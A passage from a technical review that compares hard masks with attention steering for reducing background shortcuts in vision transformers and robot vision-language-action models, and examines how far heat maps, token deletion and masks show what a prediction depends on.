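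|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 70.5% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| Wing | 1 | 25.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Water | −1 | 3.5% | 1.3% | −6.5% |

Suppose one entry of the water patch's value vector is 10 and would be 0 if the patch showed forest. If the scores stay the same, replacing water with forest changes the output by 0.35 under ordinary softmax and by 0.13 when inhibition comes before softmax. With the negative weight, it changes the output by 0.65 in the opposite direction. So a negative weight subtracts the background's content instead of removing it, and in this example the output depends on the background more than it does under ordinary softmax.

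Subtraction can still be useful if the token absorbed water content in an earlier layer. The residual connection carries that content forward, and a negative contribution can cancel it, but only if the two amounts match, which isn't guaranteed.

The ISA paper compares ISA with DIFF-ViT, which computes two softmax attention maps and subtracts a multiple of one from the other. It attributes ISA's effect to the raw attention scores, which cover a narrower range in the last layer than in a plain transformer, so attention spreads over several object patches instead of concentrating on one or two tokens.

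### Attention moved more than accuracy

The developers trained small transformers on ImageNet and used about 12,500 validation images with object outlines to measure how much of the last layer's attention fell on the object. When they counted only the most strongly attended patches, ISA's share was more than 25 percentage points above the plain transformer's. DIFF-ViT's share levelled off at about 71%, roughly five points below ISA's.

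The table shows how accuracy changed, averaged over three runs. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures. ImageNet-W adds a watermark that can lead a network to classify an image as a carton. The Waterbirds column gives accuracy on images of waterbirds on land, the group with the lowest accuracy for every model.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Accuracy lost on ImageNet-W | Waterbirds, worst group |
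|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.9% | 39.4% | 10.0 points | 81.6% |
| DIFF-ViT-S | 79.1% | 39.2% | 10.0 points | 82.9% |
| ISA-ViT-S | 79.0% | 40.4% | 9.3 points | 83.8% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 42.2% | 8.3 points | 81.5% |
| ISA-DeiT-S | 80.1% | 42.9% | 7.8 points | 83.5% |

Accuracy under distribution shift rose by only a point or two. On ImageNet-W, the differences between ISA and its baselines are no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on ImageNet-R is clearer for ViT-S (1.0 point, with a standard deviation of 0.1), but artworks often have a plain background or none, so this test provides little evidence about background shortcuts.

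Waterbirds is the more relevant test. With only a linear classifier trained on frozen features, ISA raised accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, by about two points, or about 14 of the group's 642 test birds. For landbirds on water, the other unusual pairing, accuracy rose 1.8 points with ViT-S but fell 0.6 points with DeiT-S.

DIFF-ViT is a useful check on whether better attention maps improve accuracy. It also put much more attention on objects than the plain transformer, but its accuracy did not improve on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-W and rose by only 1.3 points on Waterbirds.

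The detection results weaken the connection further, because they suggest that a detector can be insensitive to the background without attending more to the object. The developers built the same kinds of transformer into an object detector and tested it on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and then on the same objects pasted onto volcanoes, canyons, glaciers, snowy mountains and deserts. The plain detector's mean average precision fell from 38.2% to 37.5%, while ISA's stayed at 38.6% and DIFF's at 37.7%. Yet on the original photographs, DIFF had placed less of its attention on the objects than the plain detector (39.4% against 42.5%).

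One reason may be that attention maps show which positions receive attention, and by the last layer a token at the bird's position already contains background content. The attention weight also doesn't reflect the length of the value vector it multiplies, so a patch with little attention can still contribute a lot.

### Fine-tuning with a relevance map

In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned trained transformers so that their relevance maps matched the outline of the object. A relevance map estimates how much each patch contributed to the prediction. The method, RobustViT, leaves the attention formula unchanged. Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, and masks from an unsupervised method worked as well as human outlines. Average accuracy across their models rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers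 tend to get wrong) and 5.0 points on ObjectNet (objects in unusual places and positions), but fell slightly on ImageNet itself.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) kept this scheme but replaced the object's outline with the parts that identify it. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, lists features for each class, such as "long beak". GroundedSAM then looks for each feature in 30 images of the class, and the feature stays on the list if it appears in more than 15% of them. This left 1,852 features for 500 classes. The mask for a training image covers all the features found in it.

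The relevance map comes from a method called AttnLRP, which starts from the class score and passes it back through the layers. In simplified form, if a token with relevance 0.6 drew 75% of its input from a bird patch and 25% from a water patch, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. Because the calculation is differentiable, a loss on the map can change the network's weights. With Φ for a patch's relevance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, S for the patches inside the mask and S̄ for the rest, the two main terms are

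$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

A patch outside the mask costs 0.69 if its relevance is 0.5 and 0.11 if its relevance is 0.1. A third term rewards the network for being confident in its own current prediction, which keeps accuracy from collapsing while the map changes. Multiplying out the published weights gives

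$$\mathcal{L}=0.40\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}+0.96\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}+0.20\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

Training uses three images from each of the 500 classes. Afterwards the model receives whole images and needs neither GroundedSAM nor a mask.

The features can lie outside the object, because Elisha and colleagues want to keep useful context. They mention that a branch can help identify a lorikeet and that water can help identify a duck. But water behind a duck is also the shortcut that Waterbirds was built to expose. If the language model lists water as a feature, this training would reward the network for using that shortcut.

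### Two sets of results for the same model

The headline results on the project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* show much larger gains for ViT-B than the paper's comparison of different masks.

| Test | Headline figures | Comparison of masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 13.26% → 27.76% | 16.09% → 26.05% |
| ObjectNet | 33.26% → 54.28% | 35.12% → 42.29% |
| ImageNet-R | 30.26% → 48.47% | 33.81% → 36.69% |

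The smaller gains are more credible. Elisha and colleagues report that the fine-tuned ViT-B reached 43.5% on ObjectNet for the 500 fine-tuning classes and 41.0% for the remaining classes. Its accuracy over all classes should lie between these values, which fits 42.29% but rules out 54.28%. The right-hand column's starting values also match those that Chefer and colleagues reported for ViT-B in 2022. Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the supplement to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports standard deviations below one point over five random choices of classes.

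Even the smaller gains are considerable for fine-tuning on 1,500 images, and they extend to classes not used in fine-tuning. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the fine-tuning classes and 8.0 points for the others. On ObjectNet, the gains were 6.1 and 6.5 points, respectively.

The evidence that named parts work better than object outlines is weaker. With outlines instead of parts, ViT-B reached 24.12% on ImageNet-A and 41.70% on ObjectNet, so outlines alone produced most of the improvement. Parts scored about two points higher on ImageNet-A, but two published results for the full method differ by just as much (26.05% in one table and 24.11% in another). Parts had a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet, with 82.57% against 80.25% for outlines.

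Most of the benefit on ImageNet-A came from penalising relevance outside the mask. Removing that penalty lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 24.11% to 19.14%, while removing the reward for relevance inside the mask left it almost unchanged at 24.10%.

The relevance maps also matched object outlines better after fine-tuning, with the overlap for ViT-B rising from 62.9% to 68.2%. The training loss acts on the map directly, so this improvement was expected and is not separate evidence that the network uses the background less. Elisha and colleagues did not test on Waterbirds or ImageNet-9, where only the background changes. ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and the object's rotation, so some of the gain there may be unrelated to backgrounds.

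### Steering and removal on the same images

The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses convolutional networks. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) compares ISNet, a classifier trained with a penalty on relevance in the background, to a pipeline that finds the object with one network, erases the background, and classifies what is left with a second network.

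In one experiment, they added a circle, triangle or square to the background of dog photographs, with the shape indicating the breed. At test time they kept the shapes, removed them, or paired them with the wrong breeds. They also trained networks to detect COVID-19 and tuberculosis on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other sources. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes.

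| Test | Ordinary classifier | Relevance penalty (ISNet) | Background erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, shapes as in training | 0.926 | 0.548 | 0.519 |
| Dogs, misleading shapes | 0.071 | 0.548 | 0.518 |
| COVID-19, other sources | 0.546 | 0.773 | 0.645 |
| Tuberculosis, other sources | 0.566 | 0.738 | 0.576 |

The shapes had no effect on either method, and the small difference between their scores on the dogs is within the margin of error. On the X-rays, steering did much better than removal. Errors in the test images' lung masks may partly explain this, since the pipeline needs a mask for every X-ray and ISNet does not.

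The results depended heavily on the choice of relevance map. An older method, which penalises input gradients instead, scored 0.851 on dogs with the original shapes and 0.299 with misleading shapes.

This is strong evidence that a penalty can work in practice, but it is not conclusive for transformers, which can delete patches without leaving a blank area. No published experiment appears to compare ISA or Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning with a hard-masking transformer under the same conditions.

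ISA and iFAM, the two-stage model with a learned hard mask, were both tested on Waterbirds, but iFAM starts from DINOv2, a much stronger baseline than ISA's. iFAM removed about 29% of its baseline's worst-group errors, and ISA-ViT-S removed about 12% of its own baseline's.

Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning and the cropping experiments of Janouskova and colleagues both used ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Cropping to the object added 13.6 points on ObjectNet and 19.6 on ImageNet-A, while fine-tuning added about 7 and 10. These gains are hard to compare directly because the two studies again used different networks and cropping also enlarges the object.

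The closest test within a single transformer is the soft-mask version of iFAM. It was only slightly less accurate on unusual backgrounds than the hard-mask version, probably because its weights were close to 0 or 1.

### What each approach can guarantee

Reweighting is attractive mainly for practical reasons, because the model runs once per image, a bad mask at test time cannot hide the object, and context remains available when it helps. Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning can improve an existing model with little extra training, whereas ISA requires training with the new attention operation. A penalty is probably less suitable for specialised images, because the supplement to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* warns that the language model's features may be imprecise or incomplete in medicine and satellite imaging.

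Models trained on masked images do not reliably work without the mask at test time. When Bassi and colleagues removed the segmentation network from their COVID-19 pipeline and gave the classifier whole X-rays, its F1 score fell from 0.645 to 0.217. The same change had a much smaller effect on the frozen bird transformer, which lost about five points on new backgrounds.

Removing patches is better when a hidden dependence on the background would be harmful. Aniraj and colleagues object that soft attention leaves every location with some weight. A relevance penalty has a similar limit. It acts only on the training images, so it can make a model less sensitive to the backgrounds in them, but an unfamiliar background may still change the prediction. An early hard mask prevents the patches it removes from affecting the prediction, and a person can check which patches those are.

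## Masking the camera images of robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, usually after learning from recorded demonstrations. If all the demonstrations show the same table and gripper, the model can learn to rely on how they look and may then fail at a familiar task when either changes.

Two methods from 2026 each address one part of this problem. Artificial Foveated Perception (AFP) deals with the surroundings by steering the model's attention during training, much like Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning. Cloak removes the gripper's patches with a hard mask.

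### Steering the robot's attention

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 bird experiment as an influence on its method, AFP. However, AFP leaves the background in the image and uses a soft mask only as a target for the model's attention during fine-tuning. The finished model receives the whole image and needs no mask.

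A small network predicts the mask from the camera image and the instruction. It gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, with high values for the objects to handle, the robot's hand and other regions that matter for the action. Sun and colleagues trained it on 380,574 images from real and simulated robots. To label them, people clicked on the relevant regions in a few frames of each recording, and segmentation software extended the labels to the remaining frames.

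During fine-tuning, AFP averages the robot model's attention to each image token over the trainable layers, heads and query positions. If a is the resulting list of attention values and w the mask shrunk to the same grid, the additional loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFP}}=\left\lVert\frac{a}{\sum_i a_i}-\frac{w}{\sum_i w_i}\right\rVert^2$$

If an image has four patches and the mask marks the first two equally, the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Attention of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) gives a loss of 0.18, while attention of (0.5, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05) gives a loss of 0.015.

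The model also has to learn the right movements, and the two goals can conflict. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, AFP removes the part of the attention gradient that opposes the action gradient. For example, if the action gradient is (1, 0) and the attention gradient is (−1, 2), AFP changes the attention gradient to (0, 2). Without this correction, the total loss spiked and training became unstable.

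The correction was needed 11,152 times in 20,000 training steps. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradients often conflict, but two unrelated gradients would also oppose each other about half the time. The instability is better evidence that the conflict matters.

### Familiar and altered scenes

Sun and colleagues tested AFP on eight simulated tasks, including stacking, preparing coffee and clearing away a mug. They fine-tuned four robot models on 500 demonstrations per task. Three are vision-language-action models, and the fourth, Motus, builds on a network trained to predict how a scene will change. The altered scenes contained three to five unrelated objects placed randomly on the tabletop. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

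| Model | Familiar scenes, ordinary fine-tuning | Familiar scenes, AFP | Altered scenes, ordinary fine-tuning | Altered scenes, AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78% | 82% | 34% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 65% | 27% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 83% | 88% | 41% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 89% | 53% | 79% |

In the altered scenes, AFP raised the success rate of every model on every task. The largest gains were on long tasks such as Kitchen, where π0.5 went from 22% to 59%. Even with AFP, all four models did clearly worse than in familiar scenes.

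The experiment has no control with random or deliberately wrong masks, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on marking the right regions. The altered scenes also test only one kind of change, since they add objects to the table but leave the task and the rest of the setting unchanged.

AFP had a much larger effect on the attention maps. For π0.5, the maps' overlap with regions a person had marked as relevant rose from 0.170 to 0.934 in familiar scenes and from 0.159 to 0.916 in altered ones. But the loss trains the model to produce such maps, so the success rates are better evidence that the model relies less on distractions.

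Sun and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 300 demonstrations per task and 30 attempts in each condition. The changes included spare furniture parts, unfamiliar socks and an open cabinet door that had always been closed in training.

| Task | Familiar scene, successes of 30 | Altered scene, successes of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling a drawer | 22 → 25 | 9 → 20 |
| Assembling a lamp | 17 → 20 | 6 → 16 |
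| Assembling a table | 12 → 15 | 4 → 11 |
| Folding cloth | 20 → 22 | 14 → 17 |
| Storing clothes in a cabinet | 19 → 21 | 7 → 16 |

Across all five tasks, AFP raised the number of successes in altered scenes from 40 to 80 out of 150 attempts. The improvement on cloth folding is small enough to be due to chance, and the robot still failed to assemble the table in 19 of 30 attempts. Sun and colleagues warn that AFP may also fail when it is unclear which regions matter, when objects are largely hidden, or when a scene differs too much from the labelled images.

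AFP also reduced the fine-tuning needed on some tasks. On three long simulated tasks (Kitchen, Coffee Preparation and Three Piece Assembly), π0.5 reached a high success rate considerably earlier in fine-tuning with AFP. The benefit was modest on short tasks with an easily visible object. Sun and colleagues show this with learning curves but give no overall figure for training steps saved. The saving does not account for the work of labelling the masks, although a trained mask network can serve several robot models.

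### Hiding the gripper from its own camera

Many robot arms have a camera at the wrist, and the gripper fills a large part of its view. A model trained with one gripper comes to depend on that gripper's appearance. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) hides the gripper in this camera's images so that the model can work with another gripper, or even a five-fingered hand, without new demonstrations.

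Cloak needs no segmentation network because the robot's shape is already known. A simulator uses the joint positions and the camera's position to calculate which pixels the gripper covers. The camera positions recorded in the training data were too imprecise, so Piseno and colleagues re-estimated them for each recording by matching the simulated gripper to the pixels that stayed dark and changed little.

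The model, a version of π0.5, divides the wrist image into 256 patches. Cloak masks a patch if the gripper covers more than half of it. It uses the one-way attention mask, in which no token can attend to masked tokens, but masked tokens can still attend to visible ones. The mask applies in every layer of the image encoder and in the later layers, which combine the image with the instruction and the robot's joint positions. Without the mask there, the gripper could still influence the robot's actions.

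The gap left by the mask still has the gripper's outline, and the model could come to rely on that instead. During training, Cloak therefore adds random rounded shapes to the mask and cuts random discs out of it. To keep the discs from exposing the gripper, it first covers the gripper's pixels with a shifted copy of the same image. The copy also hides parts of the gripper in patches that stay visible because less than half of their area is masked.

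At test time, Cloak uses only the simulated mask, slightly enlarged, without the shifted copy. A patch at the edge can therefore still show a little of the new gripper. The second camera, which views the scene from outside, has no mask.

A new hand also has to move differently, so Cloak calculates where the original gripper's two fingertips would go and moves two of the new hand's fingertips there. On the five-fingered hand, these are the thumb and middle finger.

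### Transfer to other hands

Piseno and colleagues trained the model on about 350 hours of demonstrations with a single type of gripper. They then tested it on picking up and placing objects, removing them from containers, moving them next to other objects, and folding or unfolding towels. Each version made 48 attempts with each hand. The table shows the number of completed tasks and, in brackets, the average progress through the stages of a task, such as reaching, grasping and placing.

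| Hand | No mask | Mask with a fixed outline | Cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper | 37 (89.3%) | 34 (85.8%) | 36 (88.0%) |
| Different gripper | 18 (69.0%) | 30 (83.2%) | 33 (85.1%) |
| Different arm and gripper | 21 (69.5%) | 28 (77.8%) | 34 (86.3%) |
| Five-fingered hand | 8 (54.4%) | 19 (65.1%) | 30 (81.8%) |

Hiding the original gripper barely reduced performance, and Cloak completed far more tasks than the unmasked model with each of the new hands. Both used the same fingertip conversion, so the mask is the most likely reason for the difference. Varying the outline mattered most for the five-fingered hand, whose shape differs most from the original gripper's.

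Removing the wrist camera is not a good substitute for masking, because that camera also shows the object the robot is about to grasp. A model with only the outside view averaged 36.5% progress with the original gripper.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for robot models that had never trained with masks. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, painting over the gripper in the background colour lowered π0.5's success rate by 52.9 percentage points, but painting it black lowered it by only 6.7. The black area still shows where the gripper is. Cloak's model can do without that cue in the wrist view, probably because it trained with the mask, receives the joint positions and still has an outside view of the hand.

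Cloak's patches are coarse enough to hide part of an object close to the gripper. The method covers only tasks that two fingertips can do, so it uses the five-fingered hand as a simple gripper. The fingertip conversion suppresses tilting movements that would suit some tasks better. With the five-fingered hand, the robot failed in half of its attempts at moving objects and half of its attempts at folding.

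### Masks that have to keep up with the task

One mask is enough for a bird photograph, but the mask for a robot's camera images has to change whenever the arm moves or the next step involves a different object. One LIBERO task is to turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it. Shi, Ren and colleagues found that π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed. A mask that kept only the stove would have hidden the pot when the robot needed it.

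One way to help a robot follow its task is to change its camera input at certain moments. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes AC-VLA, a method that drops the wrist camera's image only while the gripper is closed. Dropping a camera permanently would remove information that other tasks may need.

Another way is to track the objects. *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the gripper and the objects involved in the task, and replaces everything else with a plain or patterned background, both in training and when the robot is working. A detector finds the objects in the first frame, a vision-language model identifies the gripper's fingers, and a segmentation model then tracks them all in real time. An object that first appears halfway through the task would stay hidden unless the system searched again.

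In real-world tests of picking up a cube, OpenVLA succeeded in 60% of attempts in the familiar scene and none in an altered one. Masking raised success in the altered scene to 40%, whether the new background was black or a coloured grid. For a smaller type of model, the grid worked noticeably better than black, and Mirjalili and colleagues suggest that plain masking may discard useful visual cues. These tests used only about ten attempts per task. Even with masking, OpenVLA succeeded in only 5% of attempts at a pushing task in the altered scene.

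Masks from a segmentation network can also be wrong. Piseno and colleagues warn that such networks may mistake objects for parts of the robot, leave some of the robot visible and handle thin structures badly. *MaskWAM* (2026), which trains a robot model to predict future masks as well as future images, reports that reliable masks are still difficult to get automatically in cluttered real scenes. Cloak avoids this problem because it hides only the robot, whose shape is already known. AFP uses masks only in training, so it avoids the problem while the robot is working.

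### Obstacles outside the mask

Even an accurate mask can be dangerous if it keeps only the objects named in the task, because it can hide obstacles. For example, a robot asked to put a can in a container also has to avoid anything between the two.

In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) tested this in simulation, with 100 demonstrations per task. Two of the models they compared received only the task's objects and the robot arm, one as a flat image and the other as 3D points. A third used the whole image. Their own model, RoboMP-DINOv2, also uses the whole image but adds a learned vector to the tokens of the task's objects, so the mask marks these objects without hiding anything else. The table shows how often each model placed the can successfully.

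| What the model receives | Clear path | Obstacle | Obstacle and clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and arm only, flat image | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects and arm only, 3D points | 84% | 7% | 3% |
| Whole image | 82% | 75% | 52% |
| Whole image with objects marked | 86% | 83% | 80% |

The clearest evidence comes from the 3D model, which placed the can as reliably as the others when the path was clear but almost always failed when its mask hid an obstacle. The flat-image model did badly even with a clear path, so hidden obstacles cannot be its only problem.

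The mask could include obstacles, but someone would have to anticipate all of them. Another option is to paint out only the distracting objects. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) reports that this raised success in dense clutter from 43.0% to 77.5%. The method includes checks to avoid confusing the target with a distractor, but it still depends on correctly identifying which objects are irrelevant.

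Marking objects is safer in this respect because a wrong mask leaves the obstacle visible. But it does not guarantee that the model will use the image well. Qi and Yang also tested a model that received the masks as extra image channels alongside the whole picture. Its success rate with the obstacle fell from 77% to 3% when they added clutter.

The surroundings can also determine what the robot should do. In another of Qi and Yang's tests, a green light on a stove meant that the robot should take the pot off, and a red light meant that it should put butter in the pot. They trained their model with random colours on the task's objects but left the light unchanged. It succeeded 88% of the time with the green light and 71% with the red. An ordinary model trained with random colours across the whole image succeeded only 25% and 19% of the time, probably because it had learned to ignore the light's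 colour. A hard mask around the pot and the butter would have removed the light.

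## What masks and attention maps reveal about a decision

Researchers offer three kinds of evidence that a model uses the right part of an image. The first is a heat map that covers the object, but a heat map displays some quantity inside the network, which may have little to do with what the prediction depended on. The second comes from deleting patches and measuring how the prediction changes, which shows whether those patches affected that particular prediction. The third is a model with a hard mask that prevents the classifier from receiving the rest of the image. This guarantees that the removed patches had no effect on the classifier, but it doesn't show how the network chose the mask.

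### Heat maps that look right

The visual checks of EG-ViT and SGT relied on a person's judgement of Grad-CAM maps, and some newer work reasons similarly. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) shows a picture of a cat that plain transformers classify correctly while attending to something other than the cat. It concludes from many such maps that these models frequently rely on background features. They may have done so for the cat picture, but only a test with a different background could confirm it.

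A map can look right for reasons that have nothing to do with the prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which even networks with random weights produced acceptable-looking maps. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that methods that explain the predicted class, as Grad-CAM usually does, can highlight the features that favour that class and omit those that count against it. This makes the prediction look better supported than it is.

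An attention map can also stay the same when the model's computation changes. *STAR* (2026) describes a way to steer a robot model by altering its internal states as it runs. The model's late-layer attention maps looked alike with and without the alteration, and the share of attention on the task's object hardly differed.

Attention maps also do not show how far information has spread between tokens. In their 2026 study of metonymy, Aniraj and colleagues measured this spread by training linear classifiers to predict attributes of one part of an object, such as the colour of a bird's wing, from the features of that part or of other parts. If features stayed local, classifiers should do much better with features from the part in question. With DINOv3 features from the whole image, average precision was only 1.9 percentage points higher for that part than for other parts on birds, and 3.6 points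 higher on faces. When the network processed each part separately, the difference grew to 7.0 points on birds and 26.6 on faces. An attention map can therefore highlight the wing even when the prediction is based partly on the head.

The effect was smaller on chest X-rays. RAD-DINO's most predictive part overlapped the disease in 53% of cases, which rose to 62% when the parts were processed separately. For pneumothorax the figure rose from 40% to 90%, but all the published pneumothorax scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests there were only about ten cases.

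### Discarding one token at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues tested the effect of each patch directly. They ran a base-sized transformer on the complete image, then 196 more times with a different patch token deleted each time. If ŷ is the model's confidence in the true class and ŷ with subscript −k its confidence without token k, the influence of that token is

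$$\Delta_k=\hat{y}-\hat{y}_{-k}$$

If the model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.82 without a token, that token's influence is 0.08. The influence is negative if confidence rises instead.

Two measures compare the influence of tokens outside the box that people drew around the object with that of tokens inside it. The average token spuriosity index (A-TSI) divides the mean influence outside by the mean influence inside, and the maximum index (M-TSI) divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside:

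$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\text{mean}_{k\in\text{out}}\,\Delta_k}{\text{mean}_{k\in\text{in}}\,\Delta_k},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\in\text{out}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\in\text{in}}\Delta_k}$$

Suppose the average influence of a token is 0.010 inside the box and 0.002 outside. A-TSI is then 0.2. If the most influential token overall shows a watermark outside the box and has an influence of 0.12, while the most influential token on the object has 0.08, M-TSI is 1.5. A value above 1 means that the tokens outside the box mattered more.

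The researchers applied both measures to the ImageNet validation images, leaving out 11,221 whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 patches. They compared three networks with the same architecture but different training: one trained on labels, DINO, and a masked autoencoder (MAE). The table shows the average scores for the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

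| Measure | Images | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-TSI | All three correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI | At least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| M-TSI | All three correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI | At least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On the correctly classified images, DINO's predictions depended much less on patches outside the box than the other two models' predictions did, so training affects this dependence even when the architecture is the same. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO may be the most robust of the three, though they did not test this on changed backgrounds.

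They also conclude that misclassified images contain more spurious features, but the evidence is mixed. M-TSI is higher for these images, but A-TSI is lower for two of the three networks. For the label-trained network, the increase in M-TSI comes from small and medium-sized objects. It rises from 0.88 to 1.63 for boxes of up to 40 patches, but falls from 0.51 to 0.39 for boxes of 121 to 160 patches. Small boxes also raise M-TSI by chance, because the maximum outside the box is taken over many more tokens than the maximum inside. And when a network has little confidence in the true class, all the influences are small and their ratio is unstable.

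The test was good at finding small, distinct clues such as watermarks. The classes with the highest M-TSI among correctly classified images included the space bar, the puck and the ping-pong ball. These objects are tiny, and networks recognise them from the keyboard or the players around them. A high score does not always indicate a shortcut, since the rest of a keyboard is good evidence of a space bar. Kang and colleagues also trace some high scores to inconsistent boxes. The box for a rapeseed field, for example, contains only a few plants in one picture and the entire field in another.

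Discarding single tokens is much less suited to large backgrounds. If 147 patches show a lake, deleting one leaves 146, and the prediction may hardly change even if it depends entirely on the lake. The measured influence of every water token is then near zero. The paper relates the measure to Shapley values, which average a patch's contribution over all combinations of patches, and notes that single deletions leave out the interactions between patches. Deleting or replacing the whole background at once avoids this problem, which is one reason ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds remain better tests for the shortcuts that masking is meant to prevent.

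The influence maps do, however, provide a check on cheaper heat maps. Kang and colleagues calculated A-TSI again from Grad-CAM and from attention maps, and correlated the results with those from token discarding. These are the correlations for the correctly classified images:

| Source of the map | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

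Whether Grad-CAM showed a network using the background was almost unrelated to the effect of deleting patches. This casts doubt on SGT's shortcut counts, which came from Grad-CAM maps of similar transformers. Attention maps were a reasonable substitute for deleting patches only in DINO.

In another comparison, removing the 20 tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the label-trained network's confidence by 11 percentage points, while removing the 20 that the influence map ranked highest lowered it by 20 points. This comparison favours the influence map, because that map ranks tokens by how much removing them lowers confidence.

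A more independent check added noise to the object or to its surroundings in 4,375 images from 20 classes. The noise test and token discarding agreed on whether the object or its surroundings mattered more in 60% to 80% of the images, depending on the network and the measure. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the indices against known shortcuts.

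They also fine-tuned the three networks to classify breast masses in mammograms. In some images, the influential tokens lay outside the breast tissue, for instance on chest fat. A radiologist could use such a finding to question an individual prediction, but the paper shows only selected examples and does not report how often this happened.

### Blank background in pathology slides

Pathology slides are a useful case for hard masks because part of each slide is bare glass, which cannot contain diagnostic information. In *Masked Attention as a Mechanism for Improving Interpretability of Vision Transformers*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2024) excluded these blank areas when grading prostate cancer in PANDA, a collection of 11,554 biopsies from two centres. They predicted the ISUP score, which groups tumours by how abnormal the tissue's growth patterns are.

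A whole slide is too large for one transformer, so Grisi and colleagues used three. The first turns each square of 256 by 256 pixels into a feature vector. The second combines 64 of these squares into a region of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and the third combines the regions into a prediction for the slide. The researchers had first located the tissue with a separate segmentation model and left out regions with less than 10% tissue, but many of the remaining regions contained blank squares.

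The second transformer applies a one-way attention mask, like Cloak's, to every completely blank square. A square with even a little tissue stays in.

Grisi and colleagues measured accuracy with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference scores and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The mask had almost no effect on grading accuracy. Averaged over five training runs on different splits of the data, kappa on the test slides was 0.899 both with ordinary attention and with the mask. On the slides held out for tuning, it was 0.945 with ordinary attention and 0.946 with the mask.

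The mask did change the heat maps. It reduced attention to zero on all blank squares, some of which had high values with ordinary attention. Grisi and colleagues call the new maps more accurate and clinically meaningful. But the mask itself guarantees that glass gets no attention, and they report no measurement or pathologist's assessment of how well the maps identify the relevant tissue. The equal kappas suggest that the high attention on glass did little harm. Those squares may have resembled the tokens that Darcet and colleagues found storing general information in plain background, though nobody seems to have checked.

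In the group's larger follow-up, *Hierarchical Vision Transformers for prostate biopsy grading* (Grisi, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2025), the best model reached a kappa of 0.916 on PANDA and 0.877 on an external collection of slides from many centres. One competing model scored 0.922 on PANDA but 0.617 on the external collection. The project page does not mention masking blank squares, so these results are not evidence for or against the mask.

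The follow-up also introduces a way to merge the attention maps of the three transformers into one. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the transformers that learned the grading task and those that stayed frozen. The researchers recommend a value above 0.5 for prostate slides, because this emphasises the larger tissue patterns that pathologists use for grading. The same model can therefore produce different heat maps for the same prediction. The recommended map may be easier to read, but because it is chosen partly for its similarity to a pathologist's reasoning, that similarity is not evidence that the model reasons like a pathologist.

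### What a hard mask leaves unexplained

iFAM's original title called its attention maps inherently faithful. This is correct for stage 2, which the removed patches cannot influence once the mask is fixed, even in images with unfamiliar backgrounds. Neither a heat map nor a deletion test offers such a guarantee.

The guarantee does not establish which of the selected patches mattered. If the mask contains a bird and a branch, the prediction may depend on either. Discarding the selected tokens one at a time would help to identify which ones mattered, and would take less computation than on a complete image. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that stage 2 needs 5.3 billion operations if the mask keeps 30% of the patches, compared with 17.5 billion for all of them. There would also be only about 60 tokens to test instead of 196.

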